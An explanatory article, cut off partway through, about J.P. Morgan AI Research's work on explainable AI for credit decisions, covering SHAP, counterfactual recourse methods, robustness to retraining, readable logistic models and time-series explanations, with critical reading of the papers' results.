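# J.P. Morgan AI Research on explainable AI in financial services

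## Why does the group say a bank needs explanations?

J.P. Morgan AI Research is an in-house artificial intelligence research group that the American bank JPMorgan Chase set up in 2018. It has since published on many subjects, including explainable AI (XAI), the methods that show people why a model produced a given output. Most of its XAI work concerns consumer credit. When a lender refuses an application based on a machine-learning model's output, the applicant, a colleague in another department or a regulator wants to know why. The group has published much less about explanation in fraud detection and trading.

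While the bank was planning the group, Sanoke Viswanathan, chief administrative officer of its corporate and investment bank, complained in WatersTechnology's *JPMorgan to Invest in AI, Tackle Privacy Concerns* that there was too little core research on market simulation and time-series prediction. Explanation was not the bank's first concern, though the article also gave its view that trust in AI depends on transparency. To lead the group, the bank hired Manuela Veloso, a computer science professor who took leave from Carnegie Mellon University and started in July 2018. According to *Why AI research really matters* (2026), an interview by Evident, which tracks AI at 50 banks, Veloso began alone and had a team of more than 100 within a few years. JPMorgan Chase published nearly 40% of all papers from those 50 banks during Veloso's time there. Fortune (2024) attributed the bank's lead over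 its peers in AI largely to this early start. Veloso divided the team among seven research areas. None had explainability in its name, and the closest was probably "safe human-AI interaction".

Veloso announced in a LinkedIn post on February 19, 2026 that she was stepping down. The Risk.net column *People* named no successor, and the bank declined to comment. Xiao (2026), in *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*, noted that the bank was also announcing higher spending on technology and AI. As part of a reorganisation, Guy Halamish, the new chief operating officer of the commercial and investment bank, took charge of that division's data and AI strategy. Chief data and analytics officers will report jointly to him and to the heads of their businesses. Evident describes a similar shift across the industry, with banks still hiring academics but now wanting them to build more and publish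 less. If that holds at JPMorgan Chase, the bank may publish fewer papers on explanation.

J.P. Morgan describes its Explainable AI Center of Excellence as a firmwide body, led by AI Research, in which researchers and practitioners develop and share tools for explainability and fairness. As of September 2025, the biography on the bank's website, *Daniele Magazzeni, PhD*, listed Magazzeni as the centre's global head. He joined the bank in 2020 from King's College London, where he was professor of AI and led research teams on explainability and other subjects.

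### Two explanations of one refusal

*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender refusing a loan to an applicant with an annual income of $30,000 and a balance of $200. There are two common ways to explain such a refusal.

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP, the method that comes up most often in the group's papers, computes these scores with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its average output over a background dataset of comparison cases.

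In an invented example, the model gives people in the background dataset a 60% chance of approval on average and gives this applicant 30%. If an analyst fixes income at $30,000 and lets the balance vary as it does in the background dataset, the average falls to 40%. If the analyst instead fixes the balance at $200 and lets income vary, the average is 55%. Income therefore lowers the chance by 20 points if it is fixed first (60 to 40) and by 25 if it is fixed second (55 to 30). Its Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, −22.5 points. The balance lowers the chance by 5 points if fixed first and 10 if fixed second, so its Shapley value is −7.5 points. The two values add up to −30 points, the full gap between the applicant's chance and the average.

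With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which an analyst could fix them. For input *i* out of *n*, the score is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest come from the background dataset. The choice of background dataset matters a good deal. Against people who all got their loans, with an average of perhaps 90%, there would be 60 points to divide instead of 30, and income might take a quite different share.

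A counterfactual explanation has no scores. It is a nearby set of input values for which the model would have decided differently: with an income of $35,000 and a balance of $400, and everything else the same, the lender would have approved the loan. To find such values, Mc Grath and colleagues look for the inputs *x′* that minimise

$$\lambda\,(\hat f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term grows as the model's output for *x′* moves away from the desired output *y′*. The second term measures how far *x′* is from the applicant's real values *x*. The method divides each change by the typical spread of that input before adding the changes up, so that $5,000 of income and one missed payment can be compared. It raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*.

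They tried this on the HELOC dataset, which after cleaning held 9,870 anonymised applications by real homeowners for credit secured on their homes. The length of the explanation depended heavily on the model. The average counterfactual changed 1.5 inputs with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, but almost nine with a neural network, a lot for an applicant to take in. Applicants also can't change some inputs, such as past missed payments, a problem that the group's own credit methods address.

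The same experiment gives reason to doubt how much lenders need such methods. SHAP and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, which analysts compute after training for a model that people cannot read directly. In the HELOC test, gradient boosting classified 74% of applications correctly, logistic regression 73%, and the neural network 71%. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. On data like these, a lender could give up one percentage point of accuracy and use a model whose weights anyone can inspect. The gap may well be wider on a large bank's own data, but lenders need post-hoc explanations partly because of the models they choose.

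Mc Grath's team worked at Accenture and the French institute Inria, not at the bank. They contributed their paper to a workshop at NeurIPS 2018, a large machine-learning conference in Montréal. The workshop was called *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Financial Services*, and its subtitle listed explainability with fairness, accuracy and privacy. The bank's researchers have been active at later, similar meetings. Magazzeni has been general chair of the ACM International Conference on AI in Finance, and in August 2021 two of his colleagues contributed a paper on explanation to a workshop on machine learning in finance at KDD, a data-mining conference.

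### Three needs, and the law behind them

*Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021) is a short review of other people's research, with no experiment of its own. It makes a case both for explanation and for being careful about it. Chen and Storchan start from three needs for which regulators had shown an interest in explainable AI: model governance, operational servicing and compliance. Model governance includes model validation, a bank's independent internal check that a model is sound and fit for its use. Operational servicing involves customers who want to know what happened to their applications. Compliance means satisfying regulators that the bank has followed the law.

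The main legal protection for customers in the United States is the adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that declines an applicant must state its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 adds a right to dispute wrong data in a credit report. Chen and Storchan argue that such rules have become harder to enforce as they have aged, and they cite the Apple Card. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated claims that the card's issuer discriminated between spouses. It found that different data in the spouses' credit reports fully explained the different outcomes, so the issuer had not breached the letter of fair lending law. The department still concluded that the laws needed strengthening and modernising.

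The rules on validation have changed since then. In 2021 the standard text was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that US regulators had issued in 2011, before the boom in deep learning. Five agencies, including the FDIC, were then asking the industry how it used and controlled AI, and Chen and Storchan took this as a sign that new rules might follow. On April 17, 2026, three of the five replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that runs on a large language model. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (Federal Reserve, 2026; OCC, 2026) and told banks to rely on their own risk management for such systems.

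The new guidance has one brief passage on explanation. Validators assess whether a model's design is sound, and for some models that means examining the theory behind it. For others, the agencies write, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

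The EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two new dates, the earlier being December 2, 2027. For an American bank, the adverse action notice is therefore the firmest legal reason to explain a single decision. A validator's interest in explanation comes from guidance and the bank's own prudence.

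### Why one method will not do

Chen and Storchan spend most of their paper on seven challenges in meeting these needs with the available tools. The first is that people want explanations for different purposes. A developer may be looking for a bug, a colleague may be checking for bias, and an applicant may want recourse, meaning changes a person can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. SHAP and LIME, a related method that fits a simple model around a single case, provide evidence for statements such as "without enough income, she will not get the loan". Counterfactual methods provide evidence for statements such as "if she raised her income, she would get it", which, unlike the first statement, tells the applicant what to do.

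The paper's second challenge is that the kind of data and model also matters. Researchers have built separate explanation methods for images, text, speech, clustering, recommendation systems and much else. Even where several methods suit the same problem, comparative studies have found that they agree poorly. The paper says internal research at AI Research found the same, but it gives no figures. These would have been useful because outsiders can't easily test a bank's own models.

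Their third challenge is how people read explanations. Many people want to know causes, which Shapley values do not provide. In the invented example above, the −22.5 points for income describe how the model's output responds to that input. They do not show that low earners repay less often because they earn less. Chen and Storchan also cite work from Microsoft Research in which users over-trusted explanations regardless of their expertise, and a study of fraud reviewers in which no explanation technique was uniformly best.

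The fourth challenge is that the field has no agreed test for whether an explanation is correct. Misplaced trust would matter less if there were one. The usual measure is fidelity, or how closely the simplified account matches the real model. Analysts measure it over all possible inputs, including combinations that no applicant would present, so a method can gain or lose marks for cases that never occur. The group falls back on philosophical theories of what counts as a good explanation, but admits that these don't provide a numerical measure.

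The fifth challenge is the fragility of SHAP and LIME. SHAP in particular can understate the importance of inputs that depend heavily on one another. Suppose the lender in the example records income as both a yearly and a monthly figure, and the model uses both equally. The −22.5 points then split into two scores of −11.25, and income looks half as important as before, although nothing about the applicant has changed. In an adverse action notice that lists the few largest reasons, such a split could push a real reason down the list or off it.

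A dishonest modeller can also exploit these weaknesses. To score the influence of income, SHAP runs the model on hybrids that combine the applicant's income with somebody else's balance, and many of these hybrids resemble no real customer. A modeller can therefore build a model that uses a forbidden input on realistic applications but ignores it on unrealistic ones, so that the scores hide its use. Researchers call this "fairwashing". Chen and Storchan list it as their sixth challenge and report that such tricks can produce almost any ranking of inputs. In 2021 they considered defences based on robust optimisation promising but unproven in practice. The danger is greatest for validators and regulators, because they use explanations to check on whoever built the model.

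The seventh challenge is that honest explanations can reveal too much. Someone who collects enough SHAP scores or counterfactuals can work out a confidential model's boundary between approval and refusal. Counterfactuals are especially informative because each one marks a point close to that boundary. The paper's example comes from Chase, the bank's consumer arm, which had an unpublished rule against giving certain credit cards to people who had opened five or more cards in the previous 24 months. Applicants discovered the rule, which customers came to know as "5/24", by comparing their results.

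The example supports a narrower point than the paper uses it for. Customers worked out the rule from the decisions alone, without SHAP scores or counterfactuals. This shows that applicants will pool what they know, and that a simple rule is hard to keep secret whether or not the bank explains its decisions. It doesn't show how much faster explanations would expose a complicated model, and for that the paper relies on laboratory attacks by other researchers. A US lender also can't protect its model by saying nothing, because it must give declined applicants its reasons and can only choose how much detail to include.

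Chen and Storchan conclude that a bank should settle who needs an explanation and what for before picking a method, which they call an "intent-based approach". This advice is sensible as far as it goes, but they do not assign a method to any of the three needs they start from. They also do not discuss the risk that, if methods disagree and nobody can show which is right, a bank free to choose a method for each purpose could choose the explanation it likes best. Committing to a method before anyone sees its results would take away some of that freedom, but they propose no such rule, although they call for a "cautious and principled approach".

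## How does it tell declined applicants what to change?

Since 2021, J.P. Morgan AI Research has published several methods meant to show declined applicants what to do next, which a list of reasons for the refusal doesn't do. Some adapt SHAP, whose scores don't show whether to raise or lower a value. Others aim to make counterfactuals more dependable or easier to read. Much of the work deals with tree ensembles, which include gradient boosting and its widely used version XGBoost.

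### Comparing applicants with people like them

Analysts who use SHAP usually compare every applicant with the same background dataset, either the whole training set or all the cases in it that the model accepts. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) object in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that this tells applicants how they differ from customers in general. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have had accounts for years.

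Their variant, Counterfactual SHAP, builds a separate background for each applicant from the 100 most similar cases that the model accepts. It measures similarity in percentiles, so that a move from the 40th to the 50th percentile counts equally for every input. The Shapley formula stays the same, but the average output *v(S)* that goes into it becomes

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D(x)}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

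where *D(x)* is the set of accepted cases near the applicant *x*, which now supply the values for the inputs outside *S*.

An invented example shows how much the background matters. A lender computes a risk score as 0.1 × debt ratio − 0.2 × account age − 3 and rejects anyone who scores above 0. An applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and a two-year-old account scores 4 − 0.4 − 3 = 0.6, so the lender rejects them. For a weighted sum, each Shapley value is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. Positive Shapley values count against the applicant because they raise the risk score.

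The average person in the training data has a debt ratio of 45% and an eight-year-old account. Compared with that average, the applicant's debt ratio gets 0.1 × (40 − 45) = −0.5 and account age gets −0.2 × (2 − 8) = +1.2. Debt seems to help the applicant, and the young account looks like the only problem. Similar applicants whom the lender accepted have an average debt ratio of 32% and an average account age of three years. Compared with them, debt ratio gets 0.1 × (40 − 32) = +0.8 and account age gets −0.2 × (2 − 3) = +0.2, which makes debt the main reason for the refusal. Both calculations are correct, but they suggest different remedies. Based on the first, the applicant would wait three years, until the account is five years old and the score has fallen to 0. Cutting the debt ratio to 34%, the remedy suggested by the second, would also bring the score to 0.

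Counterfactual SHAP also gives a direction for each input, which is up if the similar accepted applicants have a higher average value than the declined applicant and down if they have a lower one. The directions are obvious in the example, but in a tree ensemble the same input may have to rise for one applicant and fall for another.

To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who act on their explanations. Each applicant changes only the few inputs that count most against them, in the suggested direction, until the decision flips. In the main test, applicants divide their effort among those inputs at random, because real applicants may get a list of reasons without any numbers. The researchers measured the total movement in percentiles, and they call an explanation's ability to lead to a reversal with little movement its "counterfactual-ability". They trained XGBoost models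 on HELOC (the home-equity credit data that Mc Grath's team used), Lending Club loans and wine quality ratings. On up to 4,000 rejected cases from each dataset, they counted how often Counterfactual SHAP led to a reversal with less movement than ordinary SHAP, and subtracted how often it led to one with more. The table gives the results, in percentage points, against the strongest competitor, SHAP with a background of accepted cases in general.

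| Inputs the applicant may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | +3.7 | +6.3 | +5.1 | +6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | +1.6 | +5.0 | +9.8 | +17.1 |
| Wine quality | +7.9 | +15.3 | +15.2 | +12.0 | +9.7 |

The new method lost on both credit datasets when applicants could change only one input, according to these figures from the appendix, although the main text of the article reports that it beat its competitors on all three datasets. It led when applicants could change two or more inputs, but mostly by modest margins, and the lead depended on the number of neighbours. With one neighbour instead of 100, the method fell 31.7 points behind on HELOC when applicants could change five inputs.

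Some of Counterfactual SHAP's lead may come from its directions, which are specific to each applicant, rather than from its scores. Ordinary SHAP doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower an input, so for the comparison the researchers assigned each input one direction for all applicants, based on its overall correlation with the outcome.

A fast algorithm computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles, but for many other models analysts have to estimate them from a large number of model runs. An adverse action notice needs only the main reasons, so *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) stops as soon as it can distinguish the few largest scores from the rest. On four credit datasets, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 1.2 to 14.2, with an average of about 5. The method doesn't guarantee the order of the reasons and, like SHAP, assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated.

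### Advice that survives retraining

Counterfactuals lie so close to the boundary between refusal and approval that a small shift when the lender retrains its model can leave them on the refusal side. An applicant could spend a year raising their income by the suggested amount and be refused again.

Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, measured how often this happens. They trained an XGBoost model on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and generated counterfactuals using four existing methods. Then they removed one applicant from the training data, retrained the model and checked whether the counterfactuals still led to approval. Depending on the method, 72.8% to 92.5% did. The two methods that look only for the smallest change did worst.

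Their remedy, RobX, relies on a stability score. To score a point, the method draws 1,000 random points close to it, runs the model on each, and subtracts the standard deviation of the outputs from their mean:

$$R(x)=\bar M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(M(x_j)-\bar M\bigr)^2},\qquad \bar M=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}M(x_j)$$

Here *M* is the model's probability of approval, where anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, and *x*₁ to *x*<sub>K</sub> are the random points. In an invented example with four random points, outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the score is 0.5. Four outputs of 0.7 have the same mean but no spread, so the score is 0.7. The second case is safer because two of the random points in the first are right at the boundary.

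RobX starts from a counterfactual that another method produced. If the counterfactual's stability score reaches a set threshold (0.65 for HELOC and 0.93 for German Credit), RobX keeps it. Otherwise, RobX searches the data for nearby accepted cases that do reach the threshold and moves the counterfactual towards each of them in small steps until it passes. It then returns the resulting point closest to the applicant.

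For a harder test, Dutta and colleagues trained the original model on half of the training data and the new model on the other half. The table shows results for some of the counterfactuals before and after RobX adjusted them.

| Data and starting method | Still valid, before → after | Distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC, smallest change (Feature Tweaking) | 18.7% → 100% | 0.19 → 1.55 |
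| HELOC, nearest accepted case | 35.1% → 100% | 0.96 → 1.61 |
| HELOC, path through similar cases (FACE) | 89.4% → 100% | 2.86 → 2.30 |
| German Credit, smallest change (Feature Tweaking) | 55.7% → 92.6% | 0.13 → 2.17 |

The gain in reliability is large. The researchers write that distance increases "only slightly" for the methods that minimise it, but their own results contradict this. They measured distance by scaling every input to run from 0 to 1 and adding up the changes. For the German Credit counterfactuals, the total change required rose from about an eighth of one input's range to more than the full range of two inputs. Some applicants would sensibly choose the easier advice and accept a 56% chance that it lasts.

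A simpler fix is to aim for an output higher than 0.5. With a target of 0.7 on HELOC, FOCUS, another method that minimises distance, found counterfactuals that survived 92.2% of the time at a distance of only 0.59. Dutta and colleagues object that this produces unrealistic applicants. On a scale from −1 (all outliers) to 1 (all ordinary cases), these points averaged −0.01, while RobX's averaged 0.91 from the same starting method. But when they rescaled the inputs in another way, the higher target matched RobX's 97.4% survival at a shorter distance (2.28 against 2.94), and its points were fairly realistic, averaging 0.59. The case for RobX over the higher target is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

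No method can protect advice against every change to the model. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble there is another that rejects every counterfactual the first one accepts. The proof keeps the same trees but changes the values at their leaves so that, for example, a 90% chance of approval becomes 10%. They add that advice shouldn't survive a drastic change to the model, such as one made after an economic upheaval alters who repays.

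For small changes they offer a bound on the risk that a new model refuses an accepted case whose stability score reaches the threshold τ:

$$\Pr(\text{refusal})\le\frac{V^2}{V^2+(\tau-0.5)^2}$$

*V* is an upper limit on how much the new model's output for that case typically varies between retrainings. With τ = 0.65 and *V* = 0.05, the risk is at most 10%. The bound assumes that new models will, on average, give the case a higher output than its stability score, which nearly assumes that the score works. The bound also applies only to real cases from the data, but RobX can return points between them.

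A lender could avoid the problem by honouring its past advice. Dutta and colleagues reject this because the lender would have to store the advice and because two almost identical applicants could get different decisions. Storing one record per piece of advice doesn't seem prohibitive. Unequal treatment is a better objection, although an applicant who has spent a year following the lender's instructions has a claim that the other applicant lacks.

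*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), by a team from the University of Maryland and the bank, extended the approach to neural networks. Retraining can change a network's weights a lot while barely affecting its predictions for realistic applicants, so the team assumes limits on how much those predictions change, not on how much the weights do. Their score subtracts a penalty for how steeply the output can vary nearby, and they prove that a point with a high enough score will probably remain valid. The steepness is often unknown, so their experiments use an approximation that lacks this guarantee. Across 50 retrained networks on HELOC, it still raised the share of valid counterfactuals from 38.8% to 98.2%, though the distance grew from 0.40 to 1.02.

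They also prove that for any particular counterfactual, someone can build a nearly identical model under which it fails. Calculating robustness exactly is impractical too, because Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known algorithm stays fast as the networks grow. They too use a probabilistic estimate instead.

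### Rules for one person or a whole group

Individual counterfactuals don't show whether a model makes approval harder to reach for one group than for another. Generating thousands of them is slow, and the results are difficult to summarise. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) instead gives a whole group one direction of change, such as less debt and more savings in a fixed proportion, and lets the distance vary from person to person. The method tries many random directions, picks the one that reverses the most refusals, and then calculates how far each person must move along it.

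On HELOC with an XGBoost model, the earlier method AReS found changes that worked for only 1.7% of rejected cases after nearly three hours. GLOBE-CE reached 58% in 4.7 seconds with one direction and 80% in 5.6 seconds with three. Ley and colleagues also ran a study with 24 people with a background in AI, and analysed 16 of them after removing those who failed a comprehension check and balancing the two groups. One of the test models was biased against women, yet most of the men it rejected needed larger changes than most of the women. Seven of the eight people who used GLOBE-CE described this correctly, and none of the eight who used AReS did. On a second model, four GLOBE-CE users and no AReS users gave a correct description. The groups were very small, but the gap on the first model is unlikely to be due to chance.

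These comparisons measure effort crudely. GLOBE-CE's experiments count changing any numerical input by a tenth of its range as one unit of effort for everyone. The researchers acknowledge that the real effort differs between people and that estimating it well might require an intrusive amount of personal data.

T-CREx, the method that Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, introduced, produces rules that both applicants and analysts can read. It works in three stages:

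- It fits a decision tree to the outputs of the lender's model. Each branch marks out a set of cases, such as people over 25 with incomes between $30,000 and $50,000. T-CREx keeps a set as a rule if it holds enough of the data (2% in the main experiments) and if the model gives the desired result for a chosen share of the cases in it, either 90% or 99%. It drops any set that lies inside a larger one that also qualifies.
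- It works out which rule suits each kind of applicant best. The best rule is the one that requires changes to the fewest inputs or, in a tie, the one that covers the most people.
- It fits a second tree that describes which applicants should get which rule. The researchers call these descriptions "metarules".

One example uses census data and a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. For an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week, the rule is to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. A 55-year-old would also have to work at least 41 hours. Rules like these give people a range to aim for instead of a single point, and include what has to stay the same. But a 90% rule can include one case in ten that the model would still turn down.

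Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with AReS and two other rule-based methods on nine datasets. The 99% version gave the most accurate rules on eight of them, and the 90% version gave the rules that covered the most people on all nine. Although T-CREx doesn't try to keep changes small, both versions required smaller changes than AReS and one of the other methods on seven datasets. Each version took less than five seconds to explain every test case in all nine datasets, under a tenth of the average time AReS needed for a single HELOC case. In the worst case, though, T-CREx's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

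### Advice that can't work

T-CREx can produce rules that people cannot follow, such as becoming younger, as Bewley and colleagues acknowledge. One rule in their diabetes example requires an age of 30 or below. Such a rule may help an analyst understand the model, but it is useless as recourse for anyone older. RobX has the same weakness because it treats every input as equally open to change, and the RobX paper leaves fixed inputs to future work.

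An earlier method from the group does let the user rule out such advice, for instance by specifying that age can only increase. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, designed it mainly for models that predict a quantity, where there is no line between yes and no to cross. Analysts could demand a minimum change in the output, but a slightly higher minimum can lead to a very different counterfactual. The researchers therefore give each possible output *y* a value that peaks at the desired change *w* and falls away on either side. For an increase from the current output *y*₀, it is

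$$\rho(y)=z^2e^{-z^2},\qquad z=\max\left(\frac{y-y_0}{w},\,0\right)$$

They use Bayesian optimisation to find inputs with a high value. It makes a rough statistical approximation of the model from a few runs, then uses that to choose which inputs to try next.

Spooner and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long New York taxi trips take. They asked what would make a 0.41 km trip last 10% longer, and the answer was to shorten it by 0.31 km. The model may have picked up something about traffic or location in the data, but a passenger could not make a ride last longer by cutting three-quarters of its distance. They present this as a way to diagnose the model, which is fair, but it would be absurd as advice. The marriage rule in the T-CREx example may fail for the same reason, because married people may earn more without marriage being the cause.

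Changing the inputs to a loan decision can reverse it, because the decision depends on the model's output. But the applicant may not be able to change one input alone. Someone who reduces debt by closing an old account may also lower the average age of their accounts. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores such links, and Dutta and colleagues leave causal methods to later work.

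The change may also not make the applicant more likely to repay. A person who moves a debt into a relative's name improves their debt ratio without changing their finances. If many applicants did this, a low debt ratio would become a poorer sign of reliability, and the lender's next model would probably give it less weight, so the advice would stop working. RobX doesn't protect against this because it assumes that the lender retrains on similar data.

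## What has it offered model validators, fraud teams and trading desks?

Most of the methods described so far explain models that people can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining such models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that people should use models that are readable from the start for high-stakes decisions. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and a co-author doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. They complain that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable model, and note that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements.

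The objection is especially strong for model validation. A validator who receives a black box with SHAP scores has to check both the model and the scores, while a readable model needs no separate explanation. The HELOC test by Mc Grath's team also suggests that a readable model may lose little accuracy. But researchers at J.P. Morgan AI Research have found that even simple models can be hard to read.

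### When readable models mislead

Logistic regression, the usual example of a readable model, has a single weight for each input and bends the weighted sum into a probability:

$$\hat y(x)=\sigma\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i x_i\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Because of the bend, a weight shows the change in the log-odds, not the change in the probability. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

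Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give the example of a model that predicts the risk of a bad outcome and treats anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that one input has a weight of 1.61 and want to know what happens if that input goes up by one. Since e to the power of 1.61 is about 5, their odds rise fivefold. Alice's odds go from 0.111 to 0.556, a risk of 0.357, and Bob's go from 0.333 to 1.667, a risk of 0.625. Only Bob becomes high-risk, which neither could easily have seen from the weight.

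The researchers' remedy is the linearised additive model, which replaces the S-shaped curve with three straight lines: one flat at 0, one sloping upwards and one flat at 1. For logistic regression it is

$$\hat y_{\text{lin}}(x)=\min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta_0}{2\alpha}+\sum_i\tfrac{\beta_i}{2\alpha}x_i\Bigr)\Bigr),\qquad \alpha\approx2.5996$$

This value of α minimizes the squared error between the lines and the curve, and it is the same for every model. A lender trains its logistic regression as usual and then divides each weight by 2α, or about 5.2. The weight of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so the change adds 0.31 to anyone's risk, up to the limit of 1. Alice goes from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob from 0.25 to 0.56. A step is missing from the example, though. Converting the model also changes the starting risks, to about 0.08 for Alice and 0.29 for Bob, so they would end up at 0.39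 and 0.60.

Dervovic and colleagues tested whether people can use such weights by sending a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank. They analysed 36 of the 46 people who replied, those who had completed the training questions and answered more than 35% of the scenarios. Each scenario showed a logistic regression with two inputs and its linearised version, labelled only as models A and B. Participants saw the weights, a starting case with both models' outputs, and a change to one input. They then predicted whether each output would rise or fall and by roughly how much, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

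Participants correctly predicted the direction of the change slightly more often with the linearised model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the difference was 23 to 50 points. With logistic regression, "don't know" was the most common answer about size, and wrong answers outnumbered right ones. When asked which model was easier to reason about, 13 people chose the linearised model and one chose logistic regression, but the largest group chose neither.

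Each person gave several paired answers, so 36 people are enough to establish a gap this wide on this task. But the questions suited the linearised model. In one scenario, an input with a linearised weight of 0.058 goes up by 3.455. Multiplying the two gives 0.20, which is one of the options. The output of the logistic regression rises by 0.126, which lies between two options and takes as much work to calculate as Alice's new risk.

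The participants also all worked with AI at one bank. If they struggled with logistic regression, declined applicants probably would too, but applicants might not manage well with the linearised model. The task isn't much like real work either. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, note that people rarely have to predict a model's output, and cite an experiment in which success at this didn't predict whether explanations helped with a real task. A bank could also have a computer show Alice the new risk so that she doesn't have to calculate it.

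Straightening the curve reduces accuracy only slightly. Dervovic and colleagues compared models on 24 public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, using AUC, the chance that a model gives a random bad case a higher risk than a random good one. Straightening had no measurable effect on the AUC of logistic regression and lowered that of two more flexible additive models by 0.003 each. These models still add up one contribution per input or group of inputs, but a contribution need not follow a straight line. The simpler of the two was 0.011 behind XGBoost overall and slightly ahead of it on HELOC (0.796 against 0.793), although the researchers hadn't tuned XGBoost. The results support Rudin's claim that readable models can compete on accuracy.

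The 24 datasets are less varied than they seem, because 13 are slices of Lending Club's data and five are successive years of Polish bankruptcies. The Lending Club inputs also include money recovered after a default, which no lender knows when it makes a loan. This probably explains why the stronger models score almost perfectly on that data.

Calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies, worsened somewhat more. For the flexible models, linearising raised the average error by about 0.005 and the worst error by about 0.03. A lender might worry more that the linearised model turns every risk below 7% into 0 and every risk above 93% into 1, which affected roughly 80% or more of predictions on the Lending Club data. If most of a lender's borrowers have a risk of a few per cent, the model can't distinguish the safe ones from the very safe ones or help to set their interest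 rates. The researchers advise against using it where such differences matter.

*Rethinking Log Odds* (Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, includes another way to make credit models readable. This method divides the inputs into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines their outputs in a weighted sum. A lender can then name the group that counted most against an applicant before turning to individual inputs, which suits the short list of reasons that US law requires.

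When a readable model misleads people, the group proposes a more readable model rather than a black box. This is closer to Rudin's position than to most of the group's own work on credit.

### Explaining forecasts and text

SHAP is hard to compute for models that predict from a sequence of past values. If a model uses five inputs over the last ten days, SHAP treats the 50 values as separate features, which have about a million billion possible combinations. KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, tries only a sample of these combinations. It runs the model with some of the values hidden and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

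Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, adapt KernelSHAP to time series models. They replace its ordinary regression with a vector autoregression, which predicts several series from their past values. They argue that its coefficients also converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, because both regressions use least squares.

They also derive exact scores for several standard forecasting models. If a forecast is a weighted sum of past values, each value's score is its weight times the difference between it and the value that replaces it when it is hidden, as in the earlier example with debt and account age. Their formula for moving-average models, which use past random shocks, is less reliable because the proof treats each shock as the difference between two successive values, which isn't true in general.

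Their "event detection" combines the explanations of many forecasts. Successive forecasts use overlapping windows of data, so each past moment appears in several of them. For a window of *W* steps, the method adds up all the scores that an input at moment *s* receives:

$$E(s)=\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+W}\phi^{\,t}(s)$$

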